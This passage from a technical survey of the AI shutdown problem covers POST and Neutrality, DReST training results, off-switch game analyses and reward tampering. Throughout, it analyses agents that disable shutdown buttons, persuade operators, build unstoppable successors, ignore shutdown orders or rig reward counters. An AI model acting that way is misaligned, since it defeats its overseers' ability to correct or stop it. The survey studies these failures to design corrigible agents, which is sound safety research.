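| Disable | 0 | 3 | 0.99 | 2.97 |
| Press | 0 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An ordinary maximiser still chooses Disable, which has the highest expected number of items. A neutral agent chooses Work, because 1 is more than 0 and 4 is more than 3. It doesn't use the fourth column, so it chooses Work for any probability of a press strictly between 0 and 1.

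Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better at one length and worse at another. Neutrality+ covers these cases by adding up the utilities at each length. The agent chooses X over Y when

Σ u_l(X given length l) > Σ u_l(Y given length l),

where u_l is the utility function for histories of length l. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the action in question.

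The sum treats all lengths as equally likely, but designers can change this. To make the agent plan as though length 1 were half as likely as length 4, they can train it to value an extra item at length 1 half as much as one at length 4. The agent then behaves like a maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it will shut down, without needing that false belief.

Because the weights do not follow the real probabilities, the agent can make poor bets, so it gives up what Audere calls sane pure bets. With equal weights, it would refuse Audere's bet of a million paperclips against one, which the correction term makes attractive. But it would accept a bet that gains three items if the button is not pressed and loses two if it is, even if a press were almost certain.

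### When resistance costs nothing

The condition *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* holds in a situation if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every history length and better at one. Under Maximality, the agent also never picks an option if it prefers another available one. Thornley expects the first condition to hold in nearly every situation, since effort used to resist could have gone toward the agent's goal.

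One exception is accidental resistance. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Similarly, the machine that works faster without checking its button makes 1.1 items instead of 1 at length 1, and 4.1 instead of 4 at length 4, so Neutrality requires it to disable the button. Thornley suggests installing several independent means of shutdown, because an agent would be unlikely to block them all by chance.

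Another exception arises when survival is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip at length 1 and 3 at length 2, while resisting yields 0 and 10. Resisting yields 10 at length 2 because an agent that has survived by resisting is probably powerful enough to make many paperclips. If both lengths get equal weight, Neutrality+ favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

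Successors are a more serious difficulty. The earlier action Build makes no item at step 1 but produces a second machine without a button. If the first machine shuts down after step 1, the second makes three items. If the first machine stays on, they make three between them. In these two cases, Work yields 1 and 4 items, a sum of 5, while Build yields 3 and 3, a sum of 6. An agent satisfying Neutrality+ with equal weights therefore builds the second machine.

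This result depends on whether a history ends at shutdown. If it does, the three items made afterwards are outside the domain, so Build yields 0 and 3, and the agent works. Thornley defines a history as the agent's own sequence of states and actions, but the paperclip agent in Thornley's example cares about all the paperclips that result. Thornley responds to the problem of successors by arguing that copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that people could notice the training needed to produce a capable agent that isn't. This argument is more reassuring about advanced successors than about a simple machine with no button.

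Neutral agents can also manage the news. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent has made $2 and a coin toss decides whether it can make another $3 later. If it can, people will probably shut it down first. The agent could build a robot in advance that would resist shutdown only if the extra $3 is available. The robot doesn't change the expected total given an early shutdown, but it raises the expected total given a late one from $2.50 to $3.33, because the extra $3 is now available in a larger share of the cases where shutdown comes late. If the robot is free, the agent builds it. If the agent gives the two lengths equal weight, a price above about 42 cents deters it, since it pays that price at both lengths. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly in practice, and easy to notice because a neutral agent would not pay extra to hide them.

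### Average instead of total reward

A simpler remedy would keep one ranking of all histories but score each by its average reward per step survived. The average in the power-seeking theorems is different because it covers an endless future, including the steps the agent spends off. In the original button example, Work averages 1 item per step whether or not the operator presses the button. Disable averages 0.75 and Press averages 0, so the machine chooses Work.

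This succeeds only because a working machine makes the same number of items at every step. Suppose output changes from step 2 onwards, and the machine can also choose *Persuade*, which gives up a tenth of an item at step 1 to guarantee that the operator presses the button.

| Items per step from step 2 | Work | Disable | Persuade | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Work |
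| 2 | 1.375 | 1.5 | 0.9 | Disable |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.9 | Persuade |

When later steps would lower the average, the machine prefers to be shut down and will accept a loss to make that happen. When they would raise the average, it resists shutdown. Dividing by length changes how the machine compares a short history with a long one, but it still compares them. Under POST, if each form of tampering has a small chance of failing, Work beats the alternatives in all three rows, because at both lengths Disable loses a whole item and Persuade loses a tenth of one.

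### Training with DReST

An ordinary fully observed Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, so ordinary training gives an agent no reason to choose randomly between lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that does. They called it *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays the same environment many times without being able to remember or observe which lengths it chose before. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

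λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, and k is the number of available lengths. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect in a history of the chosen length. In the button example, collecting one item in a history of length 1 or four in a history of length 4 would make c/m equal to 1.

With λ = 0.9, two possible lengths and two runs, an agent that always collects everything it can earns 1 in the first run. If the second run has the same length, the exponent on λ is 1 − 1/2 and the agent earns 0.949. If it has the other length, the exponent is −1/2 and the agent earns 1.054. Always choosing the same length therefore earns 1.949 in total, while choosing each length with probability 1/2 earns 2.001 on average. Alternating would earn 2.054, but an agent that cannot tell the runs apart cannot alternate.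 Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any series of more than one run, every optimal policy chooses lengths as randomly as possible and collects the most it can within each.

The reward for one run depends on the lengths of earlier runs, so the domain of the training reward is a whole series of histories. This domain is wider than that of the preferences the designers want the agent to learn.

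### Gridworlds and language models

Thornley and colleagues tested the method on small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. They measured *neutrality* as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it chooses each of two lengths half the time and 0 when it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* was the fraction of available coins the agent collected, given its chosen length. In the main grid, DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents trained on the ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94, and nearly always delayed shutdown.

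The divisor m is hard to know for complex tasks, so the researchers also left it out and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between a tenth of and ten times the other coin's value. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing the same length 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that even a biased random choice would be enough, because an agent that could have chosen a length directly has no reason to give anything up to change the odds.

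These agents learned and acted in the same grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. On the test grids, DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, while agents with the ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful there. The newer version of the paper reports an advantage of 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, although its final averages for A2C (0.742 and 0.635) give about 17%. On the training grids, the ordinary agents were more useful. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. If so, other ways of adding randomness might bring the same benefit.

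The newer version also covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, each prompt described a task and offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long history. After training with DReST, both models chose short and long histories almost equally often on new kinds of task, and almost always chose the better result.

The researchers then tested whether this training carried over to lotteries. In one prompt, the model is drafting a mayor's speech. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the speech scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, in which case it scores 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The change raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would decline it because the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

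| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.59, 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.00 |

This is good evidence that training on simple choices between histories affects choices between lotteries, as the theory predicts. But Neutrality requires a probability of 0, and a model that acted on these probabilities would still influence its shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases. In a control test where changing the chances improved the result at both lengths, the trained Qwen favoured doing so, as a neutral agent should, but the trained Llama was reluctant. Llama seems to have partly learned to leave shutdown times alone, which may be safe but is not Neutrality. The models were also only picking from lettered options. A later section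 covers tests in which deployed models could interfere with a shutdown.

### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes an agent give up too much. A tax dodger might reason that he is better off not paying whether or not he goes to prison. This ignores that paying makes prison less likely. A neutral agent likewise does as well as possible at each length and ignores its power to change the length. In a grid where pressing a button allows three more steps, an ordinary agent presses it and collects both available coins, but a DReST agent presses it only half the time. The loss grows without limit as the later coins become more valuable. The usefulness score does not include this loss, because it compares the agent only with others whose histories have the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning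 of "useful".

Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher J. M. Joyce, in which a stranger asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the windshield ends up intact or smashed, the driver would rather not have paid. But refusing is a mistake, because it makes a smashed windshield much more likely, and the driver would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long history over a short one, so it does not make this mistake. This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but Thorstad's complaint is about its performance. The agent's users may well prefer a long history to a short one, even though the agent does not.

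Thornley's other answers concern performance. A deployed agent chooses between lotteries, so it won't choose at random how long to run, and it can still invest for the future. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still on. Adding the total earned if the agent shuts down early to the total earned if it stays on gives $2 for the first action and $3 for the second, so an agent that weights the two lengths equally invests. The agent can also protect itself from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot hit by a car has not shut down, and a neutral robot will wait for a gap in the traffic.

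But neutral agents are reckless about provoking shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly and almost certainly stay on to earn another $100, or steal $2 and almost certainly be shut down before it can earn more. Stealing yields $1 more whether the agent is shut down early or stays on, so the agent steals, and its expected total falls from $100 to $3. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down, which it will not resist, and retraining it to care about the law. Designers would then have many attempts at getting the agent's other preferences right, instead of one. This works for theft, but not for reckless acts that cause irreversible harm.

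The loss from shorter operation is smaller when people control the length, since an operator who wants more items can leave the machine on. The loss is harder to avoid when the operator is about to press the button by mistake. Warning the operator would take time and slightly lower the machine's output at both lengths, so a neutral machine gives no warning. Designers could reward warnings within each length, but they would then have to distinguish useful information from attempts to talk the operator out of pressing the button.

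## The off-switch game: rewards that depend on what a human wants

In the off-switch game, the agent's utility is still a function of outcomes, but it also depends on a human preference that the agent doesn't know. A press of the button is evidence about that preference. The agents discussed so far learn nothing about their goals from a press. The machine that counts items, for example, already knows what an item is worth, so a press can only leave it with fewer items or, with the right compensation, no worse off.

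One can write such a utility as U(x, θ), where x is an outcome and θ stands for what the human wants. Adding θ to the state would make the utility an ordinary reward on states, except that the agent cannot observe θ.

### The game and its payoffs

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017) describes one round of play between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U_a to the human. The human knows U_a but cannot write down a utility function for the robot to follow. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but has only a probability distribution over U_a. It moves first, and can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide.

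| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if the human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U_a |
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the best it can do without the human:

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0},

where π(U_a) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U_a.

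Suppose the action is worth +6 or −4 with equal probability. Acting is then worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action if it is worth 6 and presses the switch if it is worth −4, so waiting is worth 3 and Δ is 2. Δ equals the average loss the human prevents, since acting would lose 4 half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, Δ is always the smaller of two amounts: the average gain from the cases where the action is good (here 3) and the average loss from the cases where it is bad (here 2). Neither can be negative, so the robot never does better by bypassing the switch. If it thinks both cases are possible, waiting is strictly best. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, as it would if the reward for being off were set too high.

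### Why the press has to be informative

If a coin toss replaces the human, waiting leads to the action half the time, whatever the action is worth, so waiting is worth half of 1, or 0.5. Δ falls to −0.5, and the robot bypasses the switch. The switch is pressed half the time in both versions, but only the rational human's press depends on U_a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an uninformative press to a lightning strike.

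Uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is correct behaves exactly as if it were maximising their average, if it cannot learn more about which is correct. A robot facing the coin toss cannot learn more, so it values the action at the average, 1, and treats the switch as an obstacle.

The button example shows the same difference. Suppose each item is equally likely to be worth 1 or −0.5 to the operator, and only the operator knows which. An item is worth 0.25 on average.

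| When the operator presses | Work | Disable | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if items are harmful | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| On a coin toss | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the first row, the machine makes four good items or one bad one. In the second, it makes 2.5 items on average, worth 0.25 each, and does better by disabling the button. The reward has the same domain in both rows. When the press is informative, the machine does better by leaving the button alone even if tampering is free, because disabling it would be worth 1 and leaving it alone is worth 1.75. Under utility indifference, the two options would tie if tampering were free.

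### Confidence and human error

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The values are still +6 and −4, and we assume the human is equally likely to make the wrong choice in either case.

| Robot's probability that the action is worth 6 | Acting | Waiting for a rational human | Δ | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 6.9% |
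| 99% | 5.9 | 5.94 | 0.04 | 0.67% |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of an action's value to the human learns nothing from the human's answer. If it is certain that the value is positive, acting and waiting are equally good when the human never errs, and acting is better when the human might. If it is certain that the action is worth −4, it switches itself off, because the human might approve the action by mistake if it waited.

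Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Five numbers are enough: the probability p that the action is good, its average value g when good and b when bad, and the probabilities r and q that the human decides correctly in the good case and the bad case. Waiting is then worth

p·r·g + (1 − p)(1 − q)·b.

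(The printed theorem has q in place of 1 − q, but the proof gives this version.) The robot prefers waiting to acting when the losses it expects the human to prevent exceed the gains it expects the human to block.

Allowing bad actions and stopping good ones therefore affect the robot's choice differently. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that its action is good. If a lenient human allows every good action and catches half the bad ones, waiting is worth 5.2, so the robot waits. If a cautious human stops every bad action but also half the good ones, waiting is worth only 2.7, so the robot acts. An operator who presses the switch whenever in doubt therefore gives a confident robot more reason to bypass it.

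Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U_a/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then, as Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove, it does at least as well by waiting exactly when

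|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, as in the example of +6 and −4, the robot waits for any β up to 12.5. A human with a β of 12.5 would wrongly block an action worth 6 about 38% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the limit on β drops to 0.5.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more possible actions. They also don't think a robot should always wait. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

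### A mistake that the robot's uncertainty leaves out

The robot's uncertainty protects people only if what the person actually wants is among the possibilities it considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a programming error can remove this protection. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a class of games, now often called assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a utility function that only the person knows.

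In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error and the robot maximises 2 + 52θ, so it believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain about θ and still assumes that the human is right at least 99% of the time. But because both values exceed 1, nothing the human says can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down.

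In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases alone lower the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome has a payoff above 2, so the human's average payoff is negative whatever instructions they give. A robot that allowed for a sign error could have learned from the shutdown order. Carey replies that designers would then have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

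Checking the robot's model against human behaviour can fail too. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey for a trial period, then defer permanently if it has predicted the human's choices badly. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human choose the good one every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and from then on performs the bad one, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

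A robot can also become certain by learning. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) discusses this problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call *fully updated deference*. Once the robot has learned all it can, it gets no new information from the human's instructions. This may be harmless if it has learned the right preferences. But Gleave imagines an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that the user is embarrassed to have such plain tastes.

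Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot might disable the switch, learn what people want from something other than the human's decision, and only then decide whether to act. In the example with equal chances, waiting is worth 2.5 if the human errs 10% of the time. If the robot could learn U_a from old messages, disabling the switch and reading them would be worth 3.

### Repeated rounds and questions that take time

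The original game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down misses no later opportunities. Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot now knows that this action is bad, but the other might be good, and 99 rounds remain. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next round.

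A third reply solves this problem. If the human can also say "wait", meaning that the robot should drop the proposal but stay on, a rational human will order a shutdown only when no available action is worth taking. The order then gives the robot the information it needs to comply.

People judge long plans less reliably than single actions, and a robot that expects the human to make mistakes has less reason to obey. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the robot ask about one small step at a time. But each question takes up the human's time, so the robot should ask only when Δ is greater than the value of that time. At 99% confidence in the example above, it would act without asking if that value were over 0.04. This may be what people want, since an assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate would be of little use.

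Freedman and Gleave add that when their agents ignore a shutdown order, they usually pause or look for a better proposal, and seldom carry out the plan the human has just rejected. This is reassuring if the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated, but Carey's faulty robot goes straight on to the harmful action.

### When the robot has private information

A rational human may still lack facts that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a game about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot is an assistant that has code written for one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

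| Operating system | Running older code | Running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, and the human follows the same rule, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so an assistant that shares the human's goal and faces a perfectly rational human sometimes bypasses the switch.

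If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait, and they would run only the two combinations with positive payoffs, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is among the best policies when the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that never waiting is among the best when the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows.

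Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B:

| Operating system | Running type A | Running type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to wait with both types of code, for a payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, the assistant does best to run type A without asking, which raises the payoff to 4/3. If the assistant always waited, the human would have to answer without knowing the type. On version 1.0 they would refuse for fear of type B, losing the 1 that type A would have earned. Running type A unasked earns that 1 and leaves the other results unchanged. It also makes waiting a signal that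 the code is type B.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. These changes never lower the payoff under the best joint policies, so how often an assistant waits is a poor measure of how well it serves the human.

Other agents can also remove the reason to wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two agents' actions is the sum of their separate values, the agents defer as a group exactly when each would defer alone. This can fail when the actions interact. Suppose β is 1 and each agent's belief about the value of its own action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so each waits when the other is off. If acting together adds a guaranteed bonus of 3, each agent's contribution has a mean of 4 when the other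 acts. That is above the limit of 2, so neither gains by waiting once the other has decided to act.

### Neth's three premises

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the original result relies on three strong premises: the robot maximises expected utility, it is certain to revise its beliefs by *conditionalisation* (the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence), and it has perfect access to the human's preferences.

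The first two premises come from a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. An agent that meets them never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Neth points out that designers might want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that doesn't assign exact probabilities when it knows little. Both kinds sometimes prefer to avoid evidence, because it might mislead them.

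As for the second premise, exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent would know that its updating might go wrong. If it gives this any nonzero probability, it should refuse free evidence in some situations.

These two objections apply when the robot has to interpret the human's answer and then choose what to do, as Neth partly acknowledges in a note. They do not affect the simplest version of the game, where the answer takes effect automatically. In that version, waiting for a perfectly rational human yields U_a if that is positive and 0 if it is not, which is always at least as good as acting or switching off. A robot that considered only the worst case, or updated its beliefs badly, would therefore wait as well.

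The third premise is more vulnerable. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which a robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5, because Alice approves with probability 0.9 and the booking is then worth 45 on average.

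Suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears it or Alice is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. For any smaller error rate, a sufficiently confident Rob would do the same. Programming Rob to assume that people never mislead it would make Rob bad at tasks that require an accurate view of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

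The example also shows the difference between learning from Alice and deferring to her. With an error rate of 2%, asking and then obeying is worth 39.68. Asking while remaining free to ignore the answer is worth 40, because Rob would make the booking even if Alice seemed to refuse. Rob therefore loses nothing by listening to Alice, but loses 0.32 by committing to obey her answer.

Neth accepts that it looks reasonable for Rob to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to free designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer anyway. If deference depends on the robot's prior beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard.

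The 1.2% threshold depends on Rob thinking that a booking could do little harm. A robot that gave a 1% chance to a loss of 1,000, and otherwise expected a gain of 45, would ask unless the human erred more than about 18% of the time. Robots that judge the risks sensibly would still ask before a drastic step even if the human erred fairly often. The danger is a robot that wrongly considers such a step harmless. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange. A robot that was sure people would not mind might go ahead without asking, and a single decision like that could be irreversible.

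Neth concludes that attempts to prove AI beneficial face a dilemma. Strong premises give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real agents, while weak premises apply to more agents but guarantee little.

### Learning preferences from choices

The original game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives it from what the human has told the robot. In the paper's example, the human compares pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much the human would like every other amount, with a margin of error. It can then make a new recipe, keep to the human's best recipe so far, or propose the new one and let the human decide.

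They treat the human as *boundedly rational*, which here means liable to choose almost at random between recipes of similar quality. Their results agree with the original ones. An uncertain robot should always defer to a rational human, and a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a human who makes mistakes. If each question takes effort, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a rational human.

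Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, in each of which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that tracked uncertainty, using any of three methods, sometimes deferred, and all three methods led to similar decisions. The researchers compare the single estimate to the output of an ordinary neural network and advise against building assistants that way. The simulation supports this advice for a robot that explicitly calculates the value of waiting. A trained network might not make such a calculation, so the simulation does not show that it would bypass its off switch.

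Some apparent mistakes may come from the way people are asked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers the common method of training language models on human choices between two answers. The person has to pick one, even if the answers are good in such different ways that neither seems better and the two don't seem equal. The same person may pick the other answer if asked again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks irrational to the robot, which gives the robot less reason to defer. They propose letting people leave the two answers unranked. Here the human has incomplete preferences, whereas in POST the agent does.

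### Deferring whatever the robot believes

In all these versions, the robot obeys because it thinks the human is probably right. Thorstad's point that a shutdown request can change an agent's beliefs is about the same kind of deference. Another kind of robot would stop when told to even if it were sure the human was wrong. The two kinds behave differently only when the robot is confident that the human is wrong, which is when people would most need the switch if the robot were faulty.

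Unconditional obedience also has a disadvantage when the robot is right. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Milli and colleagues that if people are not perfectly rational, as in the extreme case of the toddler in the self-driving car, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* tests the second kind of robot by making it obey any shutdown order automatically. The human first tells the robot to take the safe action. A working robot complies, for a payoff of 1. A faulty robot starts the risky action and the human shuts it down, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 0.9, whereas it was negative when the robot could ignore the order.

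But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the order would take effect, it does so, and the average becomes negative again. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module. Even if the rest of the system has the wrong reward function and prior, it should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it.

Other designs give an agent a reason to wait that doesn't depend on what the human knows. Nayebi's ranked utilities reward waiting itself, and *The Oversight Game* is about when to use limited human oversight, without any uncertainty about preferences. Gleave suggests that a useful assistant needs some of both kinds of deference, asking when unsure and stopping when told to, but knows of no good theory that combines them. Combining them is difficult because a robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to keep the switch working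 only while it expects to learn from the human. Once it is confident, a rule that forces it to obey is an obstacle to its goal, like the button in the original example.

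## Reward tampering: rewarding the signal or the state it measures

So far, the machine in the button example has received a reward of 1 directly for each item. A real machine would get its reward from a device, such as a counter on the production line, and the counter's reading can differ from the number of items. *Reward tampering* means raising the reward by changing the reward function, its inputs or its signal instead of doing the intended task.

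Suppose the machine has one more action at step 1, *Rig*, which ruins both the counter and the production line. The machine never makes an item, but from step 2 onward the counter reads 10 on every step while the machine is on. The operator still presses the button half the time, as they do after Work.

| What the machine maximises | Work | Disable | Press | Rig | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
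| Counter readings | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | 15 | Rig |
| Items | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Disable |

A machine rewarded for items has no reason to rig the counter, although it still disables the shutdown button. Rewarding it for the counter's readings gives it far more to lose from shutdown, because it can rig the counter. A button press takes 3 in reward from a machine that has been working and 30 from one with a rigged counter. To prevent a press, the working machine would give up at most 1.5, while the other would give up as much as 15. A fixed reward for being off also fails, because by rigging the counter the machine raises the reward needed to make it indifferent to shutdown from 1 per step to 10.

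Designers can also reward future states according to the agent's current reward function, whatever function it has later. This gives the same values as the second row as long as the function stays the same, but the two differ once the agent or the operator can rewrite it.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a *delusion box*, meaning any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs. Part of each action is a program that converts what the environment sends into what the agent observes. They considered four agents modelled on AIXI:

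| Agent | What its utility scores | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The reward it receives | Yes |
| Goal seeker | Whether its observations so far count as reaching the goal | Yes |
| Predictor | Whether it predicted its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge seeker | How many possible environments its history has ruled out | Not consistently |

Once the reward maximiser assigns a high enough probability to the box existing, it programs the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. If honest work earns an average reward of r̄ per step, any probability above 1/(2 − r̄) is enough. This threshold is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5.

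The goal seeker's utility is defined over observation histories, but this wider domain does not protect it, because the box can supply any sequence of observations that counts as success. The goal seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world. The reward maximiser, however, changes only its reward and still sees everything else, including anyone who comes to turn it off.

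Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0 forever. With the box, the reward maximiser gets 1 on exactly the steps when its code is intact. An agent whose only task was to preserve its code would have the same utility function, so the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau offer this as an argument, not a theorem, about an optimal agent that already knows its environment. Similarly, in the button example, the rigged counter reads 10 when the machine is on and 0 when it is off, so the reward depends only on staying on.

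The knowledge seeker also has a reason to survive, since it must keep its code intact to go on learning. An agent may therefore avoid the delusion box and still not accept shutdown.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, and that this goal does not match human goals. Dewey's alternative is an agent with its own utility function over interaction histories. If the designers cannot write that function down, the agent has a probability distribution over candidates and updates it as it learns. *Value learners and wireheading* describes how such an agent chooses. In symbols, the value of an action a is

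Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h),

where h is a possible history and U a possible utility function. A received reward has no special status here, and counts only as evidence about U.

The protection depends on how the agent treats evidence it produced itself. *Value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's workplace or home. If the drone could forge messages about the address and took every such message at face value, it would have a reason to forge one naming the easier address. If it recognised the forgery, it would learn nothing from the message about what the customer wants.

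Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the agent should first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the states of that model. If such an agent rigs the counter, its model represents the tampering and contains no items, so the agent gains nothing from the readings. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that this requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. The reply is fair, but an accurate model isn't enough, because the designers must also find the part of the model that represents items and attach the utility to it.

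### Judging the future by the present function

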